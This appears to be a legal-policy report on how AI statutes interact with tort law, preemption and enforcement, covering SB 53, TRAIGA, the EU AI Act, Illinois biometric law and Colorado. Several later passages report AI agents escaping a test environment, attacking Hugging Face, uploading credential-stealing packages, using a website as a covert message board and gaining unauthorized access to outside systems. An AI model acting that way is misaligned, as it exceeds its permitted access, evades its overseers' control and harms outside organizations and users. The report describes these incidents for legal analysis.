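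Utah's program has some protection against that. Companies in any industry may apply, and Legion Health has since obtained an agreement for prescription renewals too. Either side can end Doctronic's agreement at any time for any reason, which also makes it a shaky basis for a large investment. Margaret Woolley Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, said in the department's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the office gives companies "the certainty necessary" to develop products, but that certainty lasts only as long as the agreement does.

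Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical license to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A general license would be open to any company that met the standard and would last longer than a one-year pilot. Legislators would first have to decide what an AI must prove, and so far the evidence from Utah is a few months of results from prescription renewals that doctors were still approving.

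## Whether an AI statute adds to general law or replaces it

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets the company's software renew prescriptions but leaves injured patients free to sue. Most safety statutes are similar. They add to general law because they impose duties on a company without promising that fulfilling them will protect it from liability. A statute can also replace general law, for example by making compliance a defense or by barring cities and states from requiring more. The same duties can therefore burden or protect a developer, depending on whether the statute adds to general law or replaces it.

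### What obeying a statute is worth in court

The usual rule comes from the common law, which judges develop case by case. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 14, a company that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident the company caused and to protect people like the victim. Under section 16, a company can use its compliance with the statute as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide it should have done more.

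Suppose a state requires driverless cars to come to a stable stop if the driving system fails, as Texas does. A company leaves this feature out, its system fails, and the car rolls through a junction and hits a cyclist. The cyclist's lawyer only has to show that the company broke the statute and that this caused the injury, and doesn't have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have built in a safe stop, as they would without the statute.

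Another company's car does stop, but in the fast lane of an unlit freeway, where a truck hits it and injures the passenger. This company obeyed the statute, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have designed the car to reach the shoulder. The statute therefore worsened the first company's legal position and barely improved the second's. For this reason, lawyers call a plain duty of this kind a floor.

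The rule has limits, both for companies that violate a statute and for companies that comply with one. Texas also requires a recording device, but if a car without one hit someone, the missing recorder alone would not make the company negligent, because recorders don't prevent collisions. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, and California presumes negligence but lets the company rebut the presumption. Section 16 also protects a company that left out a precaution because a statute forbade it. If a state banned driverless cars from stopping on the shoulder, the second company could not be negligent for not stopping there.

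Legislators can change this rule. Illinois SB 3444 would have changed it for catastrophes by giving immunity to developers that published certain documents. California's SB 813 kept the rule for voluntary audits.

### Two seat belt cases

A federal minimum standard can become a maximum even if Congress has tried to prevent it. The 1966 vehicle safety act bars states from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. Its savings clause provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Together, the two provisions seem to leave safety standards to the federal government and injury claims to the states.

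In 1992 Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, DC. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. Federal rules required manufacturers to put automatic protection, such as an airbag or an automatic seat belt, in only some of their 1987 cars, and Honda had complied.

The Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four, in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). It agreed that the savings clause kept her claim outside the ban on differing state standards, but held that the clause did not protect a claim that conflicted with the purpose of a federal rule. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually, so that it could compare them, manufacturers could develop cheaper ones, and the public would come to accept them. A jury verdict that every car should have had an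 airbag would have defeated that plan.

Eleven years later the Court decided *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while sitting in a Mazda minivan's rear aisle seat, which had only a lap belt. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. Mazda argued that this was the same kind of choice Honda had been given, but the Court allowed the family's claim without dissent.

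The difference was the government's reason for offering the choice. The department thought shoulder belts were safer and hoped manufacturers would install them, but decided that requiring them in those seats would cost too much for the benefit. The Court reasoned that regulators weigh costs for nearly every safety standard, so if that were enough to block a lawsuit, almost every minimum standard would also be a maximum.

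This makes the effect of a federal AI statute hard to predict from its text. Suppose Congress let developers choose among several ways of testing a model for dangerous abilities. A developer sued for choosing the weakest test could rely on *Geier* if Congress had wanted to compare the methods, but probably not if it had just thought the strongest one too expensive. The answer might depend on explanations that an agency published years before the lawsuit.

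Detailed approval by a regulator can protect a company more than a general standard does. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed and approved that specific device. The statute governing medical devices bars additional state requirements, and the Court counted the duties behind negligence claims as such requirements. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer a strict federal permit system, since it may provide protection from lawsuits that lighter rules do not.

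### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In February 2026 the House was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would add to the 1966 act's rules on state law by limiting what states may require of automated vehicles. There is no sign that Congress has enacted it since. Smith gave senators a list of twelve questions that the bill's preemption language raises.

Some of these questions are about which powers states would keep. Under the bill, states could not prohibit a manufacturer from offering automated vehicles for sale, but they could enforce laws relating to the sale of those vehicles. Smith asked how both could be true. He also asked whether a state could still require the equivalent of a driving license for an automated driving system, or regulate a manufacturer that ran its own robotaxi service. The bill could also prevent federal regulators from requiring manual controls that let a firefighter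 move a disabled car, and it is unclear whether a state could require them instead.

His question about the bill's savings clause for injury claims matters most to people who get hurt. The clause preserves liability for companies that comply with some provisions but doesn't mention others. A court could infer from the omission that complying with the other provisions does exempt a company from liability. The clause even mentions a provision that only the Department of Transportation can comply with.

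Smith opposes preempting state rules on automated driving, so he has a reason to look for problems, but the contradiction over sales is in the text of the bill. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) warned that preemption could bring years of litigation over what states, and therefore companies, may do. He also pointed out that state juries push manufacturers to adopt new technology when federal standards fall behind. In *Williamson*, for example, the family sued over the lack of shoulder belts, which the department later required.

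A company that has to comply with 25 different state laws might still accept some litigation in exchange for a uniform federal rule. Smith replies that different state laws give companies a choice. Some have embraced California because they believe its rules offer certainty, and others have embraced Texas for its flexibility.

### What enacted AI statutes do to other law

State legislators can change their own state's injury law without preemption, by passing a statute that overrides what judges have decided. Judges generally assume that legislators did not mean to do this unless the text is clear. California's SB 53 clearly does not override that law, because it makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other law and preserves existing rights and remedies. A frontier developer that publishes and follows a safety framework can therefore still be liable for negligence.

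SB 53 may give injured people only limited help in proving negligence. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking ability but skips the test for one model, and a criminal then uses that model to attack a hospital, killing three people. The developer has broken SB 53, but three deaths are far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. A court might hold that the act wasn't designed to prevent smaller incidents, so the violation would not automatically establish negligence. The families could still use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

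Texas's general AI statute, known as TRAIGA, does more to limit litigation. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as inciting people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. Only the attorney general can enforce these prohibitions, and the office must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The act also cannot be the basis for a private lawsuit. A plaintiff would therefore have difficulty using a violation of the act to prove negligence, but the act would not affect an ordinary negligence claim that didn't depend on it.

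TRAIGA also gives developers defenses. A company is not liable under the act merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. A company also has a defense if it discovers its own violation, including through an internal review, provided it substantially follows a recognized risk framework such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company can't use these defenses to have a claim under ordinary product liability law dismissed.

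TRAIGA overrides city and county rules on the use of AI systems, so a Texas city could not copy New York City's rule on bias audits for hiring software. SB 53 overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. TRAIGA also creates a sandbox in which the state can waive licensing and other requirements for up to 36 months, but it cannot waive the act's own prohibitions.

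The European Union separates these questions more clearly. Its AI Act limits what member states can add to its requirements, but the ninth recital preserves people's right to compensation under EU product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old directive covered software.

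The revised directive works much like the American common law rule. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, courts presume that the product was defective. Courts also consider compliance, but it frees a manufacturer from liability only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, which is close to the exception in section 16 of the Restatement.

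Plaintiffs can therefore use the AI Act's safety requirements against AI developers. Under the directive, individuals can claim for injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data, but someone who loses a job because of biased hiring software would need to use discrimination law instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

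### Model bills that keep or limit claims

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written two model state bills that would add to existing legal claims. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, which would settle an issue that American courts have decided inconsistently. The bill lists factors for courts to consider, such as testing, security and whether people could realistically have stopped the model. Complying with regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat liability.

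The product bill would also make it easier for a plaintiff to get evidence. Developers would have to keep records of testing and incidents for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer could not produce relevant records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Access to evidence matters because general law often requires a plaintiff to show what went wrong inside a system that even its makers can't fully explain.

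The other model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, goes much further. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so even a careful developer would have to pay. The main thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. These are close to the thresholds in Illinois SB 3444, but the two bills would have opposite effects on who pays.

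The catastrophe bill exempts independent companies and individuals who merely use or distribute a model, but only from liability under the bill itself. Its clause on openly released models refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

Both bills preserve all other claims under state law, and both would void contract terms that take away the right to sue under them. States may have trouble enforcing the second provision, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to use private arbitrators enforceable, and the Supreme Court has held that it overrides some state laws that protect consumers from such agreements. In Smith's example, a Tesla hit people in 2019 while its driver was relying on driver assistance. They could sue only because, unlike Tesla's customers, they had not agreed to arbitrate, and they won a verdict that included $200 million in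 punitive damages. The 1925 Act, a general statute, may therefore protect developers from suits by their own customers better than the AI-specific shields legislators have enacted.

Dean Ball has argued for limiting lawsuits against AI developers, but in a draft federal statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, he calls injury law better suited to a fast-changing technology than fixed regulations or licenses (Ball, 2025). The draft would direct courts to consider how a developer distributed a model and who controlled the system when the harm occurred. It specifies that this guidance creates no defense and does not change the burden of proof.

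Ball would instead limit new state rules. For three years, no state could adopt or enforce new duties on AI developers concerning pricing algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health, to the extent that those duties regulated how developers develop, train, evaluate or release models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and companies with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors might use would have to publish a description of how their models are meant to behave.

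The draft probably preserves negligence law, since it lists common law among the general laws that states keep. But it preserves state laws "provided such laws do not impose obligations on developers" concerning development, training, evaluation or release, and a jury verdict that a developer was negligent for inadequate testing arguably imposes such an obligation. Another clause protects general laws that do not target AI developers. That clause should defeat the argument, but after *Riegel* a developer's lawyers would still make it. The draft's effect on SB 53 is also unclear. SB 53's publication rules look like the disclosure mandates that Ball would suspend, but a court would have to decide whether an existing statute imposes "new" duties.

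| Text | Injury claims under general law | Rules made by other bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Kept | Bars local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks |
| TRAIGA | Mostly unaffected, but the act gives no basis for private suits | Bars local rules on the use of AI |
| EU AI Act | Kept, and a violation can help prove a defect | Limits stricter national rules |
| Future of Life Institute bills | Kept and expanded | Keep state agencies' existing powers |
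| Ball's draft | Probably kept | Bars some state duties on developers for three years |

The table shows why asking only whether a statute preempts other law is misleading. Ball's draft and TRAIGA both displace rules that other governments might write but leave most injury claims in place. In Texas, for example, a developer protected from city regulation can still lose a product liability case.

### Federal preemption as of December 2026

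Congress has not passed a general law that overrides state AI statutes. It came closest in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models and systems. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Herbosch in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*.

Under the House text's exceptions, states could have kept laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, and could have applied general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A law like Montana's right to compute act would probably have survived, while one like SB 53 would not. California's permit requirement for driverless cars might also have been at risk. The surviving AI-specific state statutes would therefore have been almost entirely favorable to developers.

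In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law is invalid, for instance because it unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. Until a court agrees, developers still have to obey the law.

Bills in Congress in 2026 have tied federal duties to the debate over state rules. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* on a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Its sponsors took it from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. In mid-November, a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

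Whether preemption is deregulation, as its supporters sometimes describe it, depends on what law remains. If Congress displaced only AI-specific state laws, developers would be back under general law, including claims that are expensive to defend. Herbosch argues that a moratorium and the EU's broad AI Act both fail to achieve their aims. He prefers narrow duties that support existing areas of law, such as keeping good documentation. Such duties would restrict developers a little more, but could also help a company prove that it had been careful.

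### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most direct evidence that SB 53 has not replaced general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over an attack that OpenAI's autonomous agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

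The caption of the California attorney general's complaint against OpenAI cites two laws, neither of which mentions AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that harms a whole community. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the case is about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public.

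The caption does not cite SB 53, but the act could still matter. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so prosecutors can use it to bring claims based on violations of other statutes, and Bonta could use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. The complaint already alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework. The argument would work only if those policies were part of that framework.

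SB 53 fits this incident badly in other ways. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these as far as is known. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act also sets no standard for isolating test environments. Nuisance law does not have these thresholds for injury and catastrophic risk, so Bonta can argue from the more than 80 occasions on which, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing.

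OpenAI might reply that legislators have already decided how to regulate frontier developers and chose transparency, but that defense would probably fail. It has some basis in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), where the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that legislators have specifically permitted. But the court distinguished between making an activity lawful and merely not making it unlawful. SB 53 does not authorize anyone to test models unsafely, and it preserves other legal duties.

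An earlier accusation did rest on SB 53. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The watchdog could not seek the act's penalties itself, because only the attorney general can sue for them.

Florida is a useful comparison because it has no law like SB 53. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, relying on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ten counts also included negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida's case differs from California's because it concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but both states relied on similar general laws. California's attorney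 general could still use those laws alongside SB 53, and he didn't need SB 53 to sue.

OpenAI responded to California's public nuisance suit by saying that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). The suit could affect the other labs too, but they can't know in advance what a court will require. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against lead paint manufacturers in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. SB 53's duties are easier for a company's lawyers to plan for.

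Bonta argued that new technology doesn't put its makers above the law, and that the rule against testing dangerous things without safeguards also applies to cars and toys. He is asking for an order that would make OpenAI stop the risky conduct, and a judge who granted it could set conditions on how the company tests its models. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safeguards in place before training their largest models. If Bonta wins, a court could impose some similar requirements on OpenAI under laws that predate AI.

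## What developers and legislatures did after AI statutes passed

When California sued OpenAI, it relied on laws that predate AI, even though it already had a statute for frontier developers. A new statute that looks strict can have little effect if companies do not respond to it or legislators rewrite it first. Companies that respond may change a product, as Slingshot did when it blocked its therapy chatbot in Illinois. Others change only what they publish, as Earkick did when it stopped calling its chatbot a counselor.

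### Features that people in Illinois can't use

The longest record comes from Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which is not strictly an AI-specific statute because it covers fingerprint time clocks as well as face recognition software. It requires private companies to get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face or hand geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that they don't have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

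Several companies responded by withholding products or features. When Google's Arts & Culture app began matching users' selfies with museum portraits in 2018, the feature did not work in Illinois or in Texas, which has a similar law. Sony does not sell Aibo, a robot dog that learns to recognize faces, in Illinois. Google's Nest cameras can tell users when a familiar person is at the door, but not in Illinois. In 2022 Meta turned off some augmented reality filters in Illinois and Texas, while denying that they used face recognition.

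The Illinois act does not ban any of these products. Google could have asked each user for written consent before scanning a selfie, but presumably decided that a free museum game was not worth the legal risk. A consent rule works much like a ban for products such as doorbell cameras, because they scan visitors who have no practical way to consent beforehand.

Lawsuits over face recognition were expensive for developers. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photos, and Google paid $100 million over a feature in Google Photos. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of online photos, could not afford a large cash settlement, so it gave the people suing it a stake in the company valued at about $52 million. In a separate 2022 settlement, it agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere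 in the United States.

Facebook turned off face recognition worldwide in November 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the Illinois case was probably only part of the reason.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the state's biometric privacy law each time it scans someone without consent. White Castle, a burger chain whose workers scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Legislators considered that liability too high, and in 2024 they limited each person to one recovery but kept the consent rule and the right to sue.

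### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias every year, has had much less effect. An independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, but the law does not forbid using a tool with a low ratio.

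In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find under New York City's Local Law 144. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

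These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgment. Each employer decides whether its hiring meets any of these conditions and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

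They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. Employers with worse results may have preferred not to publish them, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law. The fine for violating Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, so a company with a poor result could easily decide that the fine was the smaller risk.

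The city did little to change that calculation. In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, but state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DiNapoli's office said the city had trouble identifying violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

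Timko and Schmidt wrote in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Enforcement may therefore become stricter, but the rule would still let employers decide whether it covers them.

The law affects developers only indirectly because the duty falls on their customers. Some vendors now commission audits to reassure employers, and others sell help with compliance. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to automate the required tests. Among the law's problems, they list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered, since the audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. There is little sign that the law has changed which hiring tools developers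 sell in New York.

### SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53 has changed what frontier developers publish, but perhaps not much else so far. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach.

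The new framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier determines which safeguards it will use. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

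OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical." But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had just illustrated.

The accusation looks fairly strong. Besides following its framework, a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments in the report on each new model. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but it should still have published a summary. Even so, if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the act's cap of $1 million per violation would limit the total penalty to $3 million.

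The watchdog's earlier accusation, over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, was harder to judge. OpenAI had rated that model "high" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project thought this rating required safeguards against a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company, which had written the framework it was accused of breaking, told Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous".

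Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's findings and argues that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and no court has tested either of its accusations against OpenAI. By early December 2026, the attorney general had not announced any penalty under SB 53.

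California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta later complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

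In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the risks. It may also have expected stricter rules after the attack and wanted to influence them.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on those models. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but did not report every incident that came to light in 2026. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch's article for the Institute for Law and AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, explains why the Act may not have required OpenAI to report them all.

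| Incident involving OpenAI's agents | Reported to the AI Office? |
| --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Yes |
| Hundreds of packages uploaded to RubyGems, a registry for Ruby code, in May | No formal report |
| A German-language website used by agents as a message board | No |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal, June | OpenAI has not said |

Some of the RubyGems packages tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September, and a Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

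The act's definition of a serious incident helps explain the omissions. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch note that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so an AI agent could break into a company's servers without causing a serious incident.

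The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice that OpenAI signed uses similar wording. But neither binds a court, and it is unclear how bad a breach has to be to count. Bastians and Herbosch think judges should read the duty broadly, because regulators need to hear about dangerous models before someone dies.

A second gap is that the act applies to models on the EU market and may not cover those a company uses only internally. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had a clearer duty to report the attack because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on July 9, also took part. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that there was nothing to report.

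California's law has similar gaps. LawAI points out that SB 53 requires a report on stolen model weights, the files that contain a trained model, only if the theft causes death or injury. Required reports can be brief, and the act gives the state's emergency services office no power to demand a follow-up. The public will not learn how many reports developers have filed until the office starts publishing anonymized summaries in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

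The EU regime may still affect what companies do. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, so they concerned the companies' conduct as well as their paperwork.

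At the end of November, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that for now companies decide how, when and what to report.

### Colorado's 2024 act never took effect

Companies can also avoid a statute's effects if legislators change it before it applies. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination was due to apply from February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026.

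Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original act that summer regardless, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis, who had wanted to revisit the act since it passed, signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

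| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated technology that materially influences important decisions |
| Main approach | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with risk management | Notice, documentation, record-keeping and human review |
| Shield | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | No longer needed, since the duty of care is gone |
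| Start date | Never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

The law firm Constangy, in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, described the new law as substantially narrower than the 2024 law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) called it "lighter-touch" but noted that it still applies to a broad range of AI uses. The new law adds accommodations for several industries, including insurers, lenders and health care organizations.

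One clause of the new act leaves developers worse off. It voids contract terms that would make one party pay for another's own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). If a software vendor sells a lender a tool that unlawfully discriminates, general discrimination law decides whether the vendor owes damages, but the vendor may no longer be able to rely on a contract that makes the lender cover the vendor's share.

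Colorado's 2026 act is looser than the 2024 act it replaced, but neither the duties nor the presumption in the 2024 act ever applied to anyone. Companies in Colorado have been working under general law, and the new act adds duties beyond those that law imposes. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new act's January start.

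### Europe postponed some duties and added a ban

The EU's Digital Omnibus both loosened and tightened the AI Act. The act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that Europe's standards bodies had not finished. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027. It also postponed requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028, The National Law Review reported.

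The delay therefore gave developers of hiring software another sixteen months under existing law. It did not affect discrimination law, data protection law or the duties for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026.

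Much of this conduct was already criminal for users. Child sexual abuse material is illegal throughout the EU, and a 2024 directive requires member states to criminalize sharing fake intimate images without consent by June 2027. It was much less clear whether general law covered a company that only supplied the app. The ban therefore restricts developers further, and legislators added it in the same package that gave other developers more time to comply. It is too early to say whether the apps have disappeared or moved to providers outside the EU's practical reach.

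### Do legislators loosen AI statutes before they apply?

Some AI statutes took effect as written, but Colorado and the EU weakened theirs before they took full effect. New York City did the same with Local Law 144, delaying enforcement from January to July 2023 and adopting rules in the meantime that let many employers conclude that the law doesn't cover them.

| Rules | Time from passage to planned start | Mainly affects | Changed before they applied? |
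| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's 2024 act | About 21 months | Businesses in many industries | Postponed, then replaced |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Two years | Businesses in many industries | Postponed |
| Local Law 144 | About 13 months | Employers | Delayed and narrowed by agency rules |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | One year | Model developers | No |
| SB 53 | Three months | Frontier developers | No |
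| Illinois's AI therapy law | None | Therapy providers and app companies | No |
| EU nudification ban | About four months | A few app companies | No |

The three laws that officials loosened were set to take effect more than a year after they passed and affected very large numbers of ordinary businesses. A long delay gives companies time to lobby and sue, and a broad law gives more of them a reason to. The delay may also reflect legislators' doubts, since those who are unsure about a law often postpone it so that they or their successors can fix it. Seven examples are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

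New York's RAISE Act is an exception. It affects only a few developers, but legislators removed its strictest parts before it applied. However, Governor Hochul had signed it on the understanding that they would amend it, so the weaker text was part of the original agreement.

SB 53 may have survived because it required so little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and concludes that the strictest ones failed while those resembling existing industry practice became law. Companies that already publish safety frameworks have little reason to fight a statute that requires one. A law that takes effect unchanged therefore may not change what developers do.

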